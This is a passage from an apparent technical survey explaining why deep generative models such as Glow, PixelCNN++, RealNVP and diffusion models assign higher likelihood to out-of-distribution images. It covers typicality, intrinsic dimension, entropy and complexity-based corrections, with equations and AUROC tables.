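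The other consequence is that a wrong model can detect anomalies better than the true distribution. If $q$ is the density of the anomalies, the best possible ranking orders inputs by $p(x)/q(x)$, and a wrong model may happen to come closer to this ranking than $p$ does. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution. They drew 40,000 samples from it and briefly trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but separated CelebA faces from the samples slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. This result is surprising but consistent with overlapping supports.

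They next argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary, using the example of a long sequence of independent draws that each give a one with probability 0.75 and a zero otherwise. For 100 draws, the most probable sequence is all ones, with a probability of about $3\times10^{-13}$, while a particular sequence with 75 ones has a probability of about $4\times10^{-25}$. The typical set contains sequences with 75 ones because there are so many of them, and it leaves out the sequence of all ones. Replacing one sequence with 75 ones with the sequence of all ones gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. If the reason for rejecting inputs outside the typical set is that a small set holds nearly all the probability, the new set is at least as good, and it accepts the most probable sequence.

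The typical set is distinctive because its members have nearly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason for a detector to require this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that typicality still depends on density values, which change with the coordinates used to describe the data. The argument is stronger against typicality as a definition of an anomaly than against the test as a tool. A user who expects anomalies to be smoother than the normal data has a practical reason to reject very high likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues would accept this reasoning, since they prove that no score can detect every kind of anomaly and conclude that a detector needs assumptions about which ones matter.

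Their own explanation is a small estimation error. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million normal images, so each has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and there are 10,000 anomalous images with a true probability of zero. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the anomalies gives each of them $0.01/10{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, and each normal image $0.99\times10^{-6}$. Every anomaly now has a higher likelihood than every normal image, even though 99% of the model's samples are normal on average and the average log-likelihood of normal images has fallen by only 0.01 nats. If there were only 100 anomalous images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough to produce the same ranking.

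The example works because there are fewer anomalies than normal images, so the probability misplaced on the anomalies is divided among fewer images. Zhang and colleagues think real datasets may be similar, since far more combinations of pixel values produce a textured image than a smooth one. Unlike the typical-set explanation, theirs does not require the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs to include images of house numbers.

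They also show that a PixelCNN++ can avoid the inversion and still model FashionMNIST almost as well. They retrained the network with an added penalty on the likelihood of MNIST digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of the clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. Because the training used the anomalies themselves, it does not show how to find such a solution when they are unknown.

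Estimation error would also explain why typicality tests succeed. If the error raises the scores of house-number images above the training average, any test that measures distance from that average will flag them, whatever their true density. The detection results therefore don't show which of the two explanations is correct.

A direct comparison requires a known true density, so Wang and colleagues treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They produced anomalies by setting half of the VAE's hidden variables to zero, the centre of the Gaussian that the variables come from. These anomalies had higher densities than ordinary samples under the VAE, so a perfect model would also have ranked them higher. The experiment shows that a correct density can be higher for anomalies than for ordinary samples. However, the VAE has a positive density everywhere, so the experiment assumes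 the overlap that Zhang and colleagues doubt for real photographs.

### A peak with fewer dimensions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree with Zhang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 and house-number images probably do not overlap. They explain that a model can still assign high density to the region around the house numbers, but almost no probability, because the house-number images vary in fewer independent ways than the CIFAR-10 images do.

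Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussians that are far apart. The component for normal data has standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller one, $\eta$, in the third, so it looks like a thin sheet. The component for anomalies is wide in one direction and narrow in two, like a thread, and has only a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The peak density of a Gaussian is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations, so

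$$\frac{p(\text{anomalous peak})}{p(\text{normal peak})} = \frac{\delta/(\sigma\eta^2)}{(1-\delta)/(\sigma^2\eta)} \approx \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\eta}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 10^{-7}$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the anomalous peak is ten times as dense as the normal one, although the model generates an anomaly only once in a million draws. Dividing each component's probability by its peak density gives a rough measure of its volume, and the thread's volume is one ten-millionth of the sheet's.

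In images the effect can be much larger, because it multiplies with every direction in which the anomalies barely vary but the normal images do. Suppose the narrow width is only a hundredth of the wide one, but there are 200 such directions. If both groups had the same total probability, the anomalies' peak density would be $100^{200} = 10^{400}$ times that of the normal images. A model could therefore give the anomalies a total probability of about $10^{-400}$ and still assign them the same peak density as the normal images.

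The geometry also accounts for the direction of the inversion. If the anomalies extend in more directions than the normal data, a region of high density around them has a large volume, and therefore enough probability for them to appear among the samples. A model that fits its training data well cannot assign them that much probability. This would explain why a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

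### Estimating local intrinsic dimension

The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of independent directions in which the distribution extends around it. For a distribution on a circle in a plane, this dimension is one at every point, because the distribution extends only along the curve. The usual estimators measure how the training data spread around a point, so they don't work for anomalies, which have no training data around them. Kamkari and colleagues instead estimate the dimension from the trained model.

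A flow turns noise into images, and its matrix of derivatives at an image gives the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small movements of the noise in different directions. Where a factor is close to zero, the model's distribution barely extends in the corresponding direction. The estimate of local intrinsic dimension is the number of factors above a threshold. No factor of an invertible flow is exactly zero, so the true local intrinsic dimension is 3,072 everywhere, and the count is informative only because of the threshold.

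For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to the image and uses the network to compute the gradient of the log-density. Near a surface that holds most of the probability, this gradient points back towards the surface, at a right angle to it. The method repeats this with fresh noise more than 3,072 times and counts how many independent directions the gradients cover. Those directions lead off the surface, so subtracting their number from 3,072 gives the surface's dimension.

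Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, describe a later estimator, FLIPD, which uses how quickly the log-density changes as noise increases. If the data lie on a surface of dimension $m$, doubling a small amount of noise divides the density on the surface by about $2^{d-m}$, because the noise thickens the distribution in each of the $d-m$ directions off the surface. They point out that the original proof of FLIPD's correctness covered only flat surfaces.

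Kamkari and colleagues choose the threshold in the count so that the average estimate for 80 training images matches the result of a simpler estimator that uses neighbouring training images. With this calibration, their flow-based detector had an AUROC of 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.730 with a fixed threshold of $10^{-10}$. On artificial data with 800 coordinates and known dimensions from 50 to 200, the estimates stayed at the correct value over a range of thresholds. On images, the diffusion estimates differed greatly from those of established methods, but they may still be useful for detection, which only requires them to rank images correctly.

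### Two thresholds

A region holds substantial probability mass if it has both high density and large volume. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its log-likelihood and its estimated local intrinsic dimension both exceed their thresholds. A detector that thresholds only the likelihood would also accept inputs with high log-likelihood and low dimension. The table lists AUROCs for a flow and a diffusion model.

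| Training data | Anomalies | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
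| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The second threshold reversed the worst inversions without training on anomalies or training additional models. It barely improved detection of CIFAR-100 images, which are about as varied as those of CIFAR-10. The method therefore helps with simple images whose content is unlike the training data, but hardly helps with anomalies just outside the training data.

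The scores for two thresholds are somewhat inflated because, for every false-alarm rate, the calculation uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most anomalies. A user without known anomalies could not choose thresholds this way. The dimension threshold can also be set so low that it rejects nothing, which leaves the plain likelihood detector. The AUROC can therefore hardly fall below that of the likelihood alone, which partly explains the unchanged result for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

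Local intrinsic dimension alone gave the flow the same AUROC of 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.014 when the two datasets swapped roles. SVHN's house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10's photographs, so rejecting simple images works only when SVHN is the out-of-distribution dataset. The likelihood threshold handles the reversed case.

The estimate can also require too much computation. Bomatter and colleagues point out that for a flow it needs the full matrix of derivatives, which has more than nine million entries for a small colour image. They consider this manageable for restricted designs such as Glow but not for modern flow-matching models.

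### Why anomalies fall where the model is dense

Kamkari and colleagues reject the idea that a poor fit causes the inversion. They point to images the models generated, which by definition match the model's own distribution. When these replaced the normal test images, house numbers received the higher likelihood even more often, with AUROCs of 0.014 for the flow and 0.000 for the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The second threshold raised the AUROCs to 0.950 and 0.987.

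This shows that the model's density is higher around house numbers than around its typical samples, but not that the density there is correct. Kamkari and colleagues themselves say that the true density around house numbers is practically zero and that the model departs from it in a region of tiny volume. The estimation error that Zhang and colleagues describe has the same form, so the two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests. The geometric account also explains why such a large error in density can involve so little probability.

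The generated images also raise a problem for typicality. They almost always had lower likelihoods than real images, including those from the training distribution. A model's typical set is the region where its own samples fall, so a strict typicality test would reject much of the normal data. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that their test worked worse when they estimated the entropy from samples instead of training data. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test rejected every batch of 25 NotMNIST images when they used training data for the estimate, but none when they used samples. The version that works therefore checks whether an input's likelihood is similar to that of the training data, not whether the model would generate the input.

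The geometric account does not explain why the model's misplaced peaks coincide with real anomalies. A low dimension allows a high density with almost no probability, but nothing in the training objective requires it, and a model could just as well have a density near zero around house numbers. Peaks on countless other simple sets of images would also need almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that the match could look like an unbelievable coincidence. For flows, they attribute it to local features that the networks learn from photographs and that also occur in house numbers. They suspect something similar in diffusion models, but know of no conclusive explanation for those, or for the low likelihoods that the models give to their own samples.

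## Variance, entropy and complexity of the inputs

Likelihood inversion occurs in only one direction. Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images, but the reverse does not happen with models trained on SVHN. When a pair of image sets inverts, the simpler set usually has the higher density. Local intrinsic dimension is one measure of simplicity, but pixel variance, the entropy of the data set and the compressed size of each image are easier to connect to the likelihood.

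### A second-order approximation

To compare two data sets under one model, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density around a point $x_0$ by a quadratic:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^\top H\,(x-x_0).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$, and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how sharply the log-density curves there. They averaged this expression over the OOD distribution $q$ and over the training distribution $p^*$, then subtracted one average from the other. The constant cancels. If both distributions have their mean at $x_0$, the gradient term disappears too, which leaves

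$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big],$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices. Around a peak the log-density curves downwards, so inputs lose likelihood as they move away from the mean. Data with a smaller spread lose less.

For a standard Gaussian the quadratic is exact and $H$ is minus the identity matrix. Suppose the model is such a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and fits its training data perfectly, and the anomalies have the same mean but 0.9 times the standard deviation. Their variance in each dimension is 0.81, so their average log-likelihood is ½ × 3,072 × (1 − 0.81) ≈ 292 nats higher than that of the training data. If the model is fitted to the narrower data instead, the wider data has an average log-likelihood 360 nats lower than that of the narrower data. The anomalies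 therefore score higher than the training data only when they are the narrower set, and the same happens with photographs and house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues applied the formula to their constant-volume Glow. If $v_c$ is the variance of colour channel $c$ in CIFAR-10 and $s_c$ is the variance of the same channel in SVHN, the predicted gap in favour of the house numbers is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,(v_c - s_c).$$

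The $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of its noise distribution. The measured variances, each a total over the 1,024 pixel positions with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

All three differences are positive and squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for images of house numbers whatever weights the network has learned. This is consistent with the result that averaging five separately trained Glows gave nearly the same gap as using one.

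The same reasoning explains the ranking under the Glow model trained on ImageNet. Of the datasets Nalisnick and colleagues compared, ImageNet has the largest pixel variance. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, has the smallest and received the highest likelihood. When they reduced the variance of test images by moving the pixels towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose.

The derivation relies on several assumptions:

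- The two data sets have equal means. In fact the means differ by up to almost 38 of the 256 brightness steps at some positions.
- The flow changes volume by the same amount for every image. An ordinary Glow does not.
- The noise distribution is log-concave, meaning that its log-density curves downwards everywhere. Gaussian, Laplace and logistic noise all qualify.
- The covariance matrices are diagonal, so different pixels vary independently. This assumption appears only in the appendix.

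The derivation also leaves out how the shifts in the coupling layers vary with the image, so in effect it treats the network as linear.

SVHN's total variance is 82% of CIFAR-10's, so its spread is about 0.91 times as large. The example with 0.9 times the spread is therefore close to the real pair, if we ignore correlations between pixels. But the example's gap of 292 nats is only 0.14 bits per dimension, compared with 1.075 for the ordinary Glow. Pixel variance explains the direction of the gap but only a small part of its size.

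### Why pixel variance is not enough

Two results contradict the version of the argument that uses only the variance of each pixel. First, Lu and colleagues produced the reversal with barely visible noise, which left the pixel variance of the house numbers almost unchanged. Second, *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) included images of a single random colour among its test sets. If every brightness is equally likely, each pixel in these images has a variance of 1/12 (about 0.083), which is larger than the value of about 0.063 for CIFAR-10, yet the images had the highest average likelihood of all the sets tested.

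Lu and colleagues conclude that a second-order approximation is far too coarse for real data. Their experiment rules out the version with diagonal covariance matrices, but the general formula uses full ones. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to brighten and darken together, so photographs vary a lot in overall colour and very little in fine detail. The density of a Gaussian fitted to them therefore falls slowly as overall colour changes and quickly as fine detail changes. Single-colour images vary only in overall colour, so this variation reduces their likelihood only slightly.

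Faint noise, by contrast, adds variance in every direction, including those where the model assigns almost none. The noise in Lu and colleagues' experiment had a variance of about 0.00004. In a direction where the training images have a variance of 0.00001, it would lower the log-likelihood under a fitted Gaussian by about 2 nats. If 1,500 of the 3,072 directions had this variance, the total reduction would be about 4,400 bits per image, more than the original gap of 3,300. The training variance and the number of directions are hypothetical, but the formula behind the estimate is exact for a Gaussian, and the plain Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 reproduced the inversion.

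### Entropy and misfit

An exact account replaces variance with entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the same identity that links maximum likelihood to KL divergence, but apply it to the anomalies. For any data distribution $Q$ and model $P_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -H[Q] - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

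To derive it, write $\log p_\theta$ as $\log q - \log(q/p_\theta)$ and average each part over $Q$. The first part gives minus the entropy, and the second gives minus the divergence. A data set therefore scores high on average if its entropy is low, if the model fits it well, or both. Anomalies from $Q$ outscore inliers from $P$ on average whenever

$$H[Q] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) < H[P] + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

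Training can reduce only the last term.

In the Gaussian example, the narrow data have 324 nats less entropy than the training data, and their divergence from the model is 32 nats. The difference is the 292 nats found above. The model fits the training data perfectly and the narrow data less well, but the narrow data's lower entropy outweighs the misfit.

The published scores allow a rough version of this calculation for house numbers (SVHN). The average negative log-likelihood of these images under a model, in bits, is their entropy plus their divergence from the model. Divergence is never negative, so their entropy is at most their average negative log-likelihood under any model, including the Glow trained on SVHN. Their divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is therefore at least the difference between the two models' averages, about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model is thus a poor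 model of house numbers, yet it gives them an average log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Anomalies can have a higher average log-likelihood than inliers without outscoring them in most individual comparisons. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to relate the gap in averages to these comparisons. If the anomalies' average is higher by $\mu$, and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two groups' log-likelihoods, then a random anomaly outscores a random inlier with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example $\mu$ is 292 and $\sigma$ is about 50, so this probability is at least 0.97 and the AUROC is at most 0.03.

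With ten dimensions instead of 3,072, the same difference in spread gives an average gap of only 0.95 nats, against a $\sigma$ of 2.9, so the two groups overlap heavily and the AUROC is about 0.37. This agrees with *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), which found that the inversion was consistently rare across 47 tabular data sets. The paper attributes this rarity to the lower dimension of tables and the weaker correlation between their columns.

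The decomposition is an identity, so it holds whether or not an inversion occurs. Low entropy alone is not enough to cause one. A data set of one image of static, repeated many times, has zero entropy, but Glow would still score it at about 15.8 bits per dimension, all of which is divergence. Predicting the ranking also requires knowing how well the model fits the anomalies. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem measured neither entropy nor divergence, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

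Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out a difficulty with their entropy explanation. If the model matched the photographs perfectly and house numbers lay outside the photographs' support, the divergence between house numbers and the model would be infinite. The average log-likelihood of house numbers would then be minus infinity, however low their entropy. They accept that an imperfect fit may be part of the cause, because real models give house numbers finite and even high scores. This brings their account close to that of Zhang and colleagues. Low entropy explains how house numbers can score higher than the photographs under a model that fits house numbers badly, but it does not explain why the model doesn't fit them even worse.

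### Compressed size and likelihood

Entropy is a property of a distribution, so it cannot be computed for one image. Serrà and colleagues instead used the size of each image after lossless compression, divided by its number of dimensions.

They first made images simpler in controlled steps. Starting from random pixels, they averaged blocks ranging from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32 pixels, doubling the block width each time, then enlarged the result to the original size. The likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew. They infer that complexity plays a major role, since only the block size changed. But averaging four independent pixels also divides their variance by four, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of variance. The single-colour images make it possible to separate the two because they combine low complexity with high pixel variance.

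Across twelve data sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. The twelve sets range from single colours to random pixels, and such extremes strengthen a correlation. Lu and colleagues found that the relationship also holds among the CIFAR-10 test images alone. Ranking these images by JPEG size, smallest first, and by density, highest first, gave a correlation between the rankings of 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT.

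Compressed size alone detects house numbers about as poorly as Glow's likelihood does, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083. For photographs of traffic signs, however, the AUROC was 0.609 with the likelihood and 0.356 with compressed size, so the model had learned something about CIFAR-10 that the compressor does not capture.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, looked for the effect inside flows by making CIFAR-10 images simpler with pooling or more complex with added noise. In all five flows they tested, simpler images landed in denser parts of the noise space. In the three flows whose volume term depends on the image, simpler images also had a higher volume term. They propose that a complex anomaly would normally land far from the centre of the Gaussian, but that house-number images are simple enough to land about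 as far out as normal images. This would explain why a typicality test in noise space misses them. They derive their inequality linking complexity to position only for Gaussian data, and for real images it depends on a pattern they observed in experiments.

### Correcting the score for complexity

If complexity distorts the likelihood, subtracting it may reveal what remains. Serrà and colleagues propose the anomaly score

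$$S(x) = -\tfrac1d\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension. One can also read it as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a photograph costs 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5 in compressed form, while a house number costs 2.4 and 3.2. Their scores are −1.5 and −0.8, so the house number now ranks as more anomalous, although its likelihood is higher.

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF, the most modern of the three compressors they tried.

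| Anomalies | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

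The correction reverses the inversions without training a second model or tuning any settings, but it does much less for near anomalies. With PixelCNN++, it barely helps on CIFAR-100 and makes Tiny ImageNet harder to detect. Part of Glow's higher AUROC on CIFAR-100, 0.736, reflects the difference between seen and unseen images, because Serrà and colleagues compared anomalies with the images the model was trained on. In the same comparison, unseen CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618.

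The choice of compressor can matter as much as the correction. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. But JPEG2000 did best for house numbers against CIFAR-10, at 0.974. A user without examples of the anomalies would not know which compressor to choose.

Subtracting complexity can make detection much worse when the anomalies are more complex than the training data. Suppose a model of house numbers gives a photograph a negative log-likelihood 1.5 bits per dimension higher than a house number's, but the photograph's compressed file is 2 bits per dimension larger. The photograph's corrected score is 0.5 lower, so it ranks as more normal. Serrà and colleagues expected the compressor to predict complex anomalies better than the trained model does, which would prevent this, but the compressor often predicts them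 no better. With a Glow trained on SVHN, Osada and colleagues found that the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.081 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.041 for CelebA faces.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also report losses, though their size varied by model. They tested Glow and a residual flow, with PNG as the compressor. For CIFAR-10 photographs against SVHN, the correction lowered Glow's AUROC from 0.992 to 0.527 but the residual flow's only from 0.997 to 0.991. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, it lowered the residual flow's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341 and Glow's from 1.000 to 0.971.

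Osada and colleagues keep compressed size as a separate variable instead of subtracting it. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training images' compressed sizes and log-densities in noise space, then flag any new image with an unusual pair of values, so an image can be flagged as too simple or too complex. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and Glow as the model, the AUROC was 0.915 for house numbers and at least 0.83 for all the other anomalies. The method may not be robust. Osada and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.999 for CelebA with a residual flow, while Kim and Yoon's version, which used PNG instead of JPEG2000, reached only 0.405.

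Lu and colleagues question whether such corrections remove the bias. They report that a Glow score corrected with JPEG size still ranked CIFAR-10 images from simple to complex, and that this ranking correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. But they define JPEG complexity as the negative file size, which is larger for simpler images. If they added this value to the log-likelihood, as their label "Glow+JPEG complexity" suggests, they reinforced the bias instead of cancelling it.

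### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon add random noise to the input instead of changing the score. The entropy decomposition implies that anomalies score too high when their entropy is low, and noise raises entropy. They first added Gaussian noise only to the anomalies, which were images of house numbers, and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose from a low value to nearly 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness steps.

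Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the average log-likelihood of inliers minus that of the noisy anomalies, and this bound rises with the strength of the noise. The proof starts from the decomposition and drops the divergence of the noisy anomalies from the model, which cannot be negative. It then applies a standard inequality for the least entropy that independent noise can add. In the Gaussian example, the bound is −324 nats without noise, and the actual difference is −292. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises the bound to 90 nats and the actual difference to 92.

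A detector does not know which inputs are anomalies. In the Gaussian example, adding equal noise to both groups leaves the gap exactly where it was, so the method needs some other way to give anomalies more noise. Kim and Yoon use a ResNet-152, an image classifier that others had already trained on ImageNet, and proceed in four steps:

1. Store the classifier's features for every training image of the flow.
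2. For a new image, find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its features and any stored set.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ to the image.
4. Use the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

An image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.7 receives three times as much. A second theorem covers noise on both groups, and its minimum rises with the noise on the anomalies. However, the theorem assumes that the strength of the noise within each group does not depend on the image, while the method sets the strength based on the image.

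Kim and Yoon also tried a variant that discards the image after step 2 and gives the flow only noise, with a standard deviation of $0.1\,(1-\lambda)$. The table lists AUROCs for both versions with a residual flow, for the likelihood, and for the similarity without a flow.

| Training data | Anomalies | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
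| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The method corrects the inversions without worsening results on the reversed pair. Discarding the image slightly improved the results in several cases. Kim and Yoon derive that this should happen when the original inversion is large compared with both the noise and the curvature of the log-density, because removing the image then also removes the advantage that the anomalies had.

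### What the similarity measure contributes

When the flow receives only noise, the score depends on the image only through the similarity. The length of a noise vector in 3,072 dimensions varies by only about 1% from one draw to the next, so the flow can distinguish weak noise from strong noise almost perfectly. If its log-likelihood falls steadily as the noise gets stronger, ranking images by that log-likelihood is practically the same as ranking them by $\lambda$. The AUROCs are consistent with this, since similarity alone did at least as well as noise alone on all ten pairs that Kim and Yoon tested, and at least as well as the full method on nine.

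Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, more than the content of the images, determines how a flow ranks inputs. The experiment with noisy house numbers supports this, but the success of noise alone is much weaker evidence because the classifier had already used the content to set the noise. That classifier was trained on a large labelled collection of photographs that the flow never saw. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this advantage and do not claim that their method beats similarity alone.

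They argue that the density helps when the similarity is less reliable. To test this, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that were slightly higher on average for inliers, then scored three sets of anomalies with a flow trained on SVHN. The random similarities alone had an AUROC of about 0.76, and the full method reached 0.78 to 0.82, so the flow added information. But the same kind of flow had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same three sets when it scored the original images without added noise, so noise based on a poor similarity measure removed most of the density's ability to detect these anomalies.

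A more realistic test used MNIST digits corrupted in fifteen ways as anomalies. The full method was slightly better than similarity alone for changes such as fog and brightness, and slightly worse for rotated, rescaled and shifted digits, which have about the same entropy as the originals. The largest gain was for brightness, from 0.983 to 0.992, and the largest loss was for rescaled digits, from 0.788 to 0.768.

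## The effect of model architecture

Simple images are easy to compress because their pixels are easy to predict from one another. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that flows give these images high likelihoods for the same reason. The training objective does not determine where a model places density outside the training data, and they argue that a flow's architecture leads it to place that density on structured images of every kind.

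### How coupling layers predict pixels

In a coupling layer, the unchanged pixels $x_{\text{id}}$ determine the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ for the rest:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}.$$

Training favours large values of $s$, because their sum enters the log-likelihood directly. But a large scale also pushes the output away from the dense centre of the Gaussian, unless $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is close to zero. The network therefore achieves the highest likelihood when $-t$ accurately predicts the pixels it does not receive as input.

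If a single layer's prediction errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the scale that maximises likelihood is $1/\sigma$, so halving the errors adds one bit of log-likelihood per predicted pixel value. Glow's gap of 1.075 bits per dimension is about what we would expect if its errors on house numbers were slightly less than half those on CIFAR-10 photographs.

RealNVP hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern in some layers, which leaves each hidden pixel with visible neighbours on all sides. Predicting that a pixel resembles its neighbours works in any image with smooth patches. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a two-layer RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although it had never seen a digit. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour, where the prediction is easiest. The other common mask, which splits the image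 into channels of interleaved pixels, also lets the network predict from neighbours.

Besides predicting pixels from their neighbours, a flow can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images by passing information between its layers. In another experiment, each layer of a three-layer RealNVP transformed one half of the image using the other half. The first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly, as expected of a network trained on clothing. The second layer then reconstructed the top half almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens with the usual masks.

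### Changing the masks and the network

If these two mechanisms cause the inversion, blocking them should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues designed a "cycle" mask that divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so information about a quadrant has to pass through the other three before it can help to predict that quadrant. They also tried a bottleneck, which squeezes the signal inside each coupling network through a small number of values: 10, 50 or 100 for FashionMNIST, and 30, 80 or 150 for CelebA. They report the outcomes as histograms:

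| Design of the flow | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits score higher | House numbers score higher |
| Half-image mask | Digits score higher, but the ranking improves | House numbers score higher, but the ranking improves |
| Cycle mask | Clothing scores higher | House numbers score slightly higher |
| Narrow bottleneck | Clothing scores higher | House numbers score slightly higher |

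The changes reversed the ranking for the grey images but not for the colour ones. The design of a flow therefore affects which foreign images receive high density, even when the training data and the objective stay the same.

A lack of capacity does not explain the failure. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two datasets clearly. However, CelebA faces then received about as high a likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the flow had learned to reject SVHN but not out-of-distribution images in general.

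Changing the input had a larger effect than changing the masks. EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 1,792 features. The table compares the AUROCs of RealNVP flows trained on pixels and on these features:

| Training data | Anomalies | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
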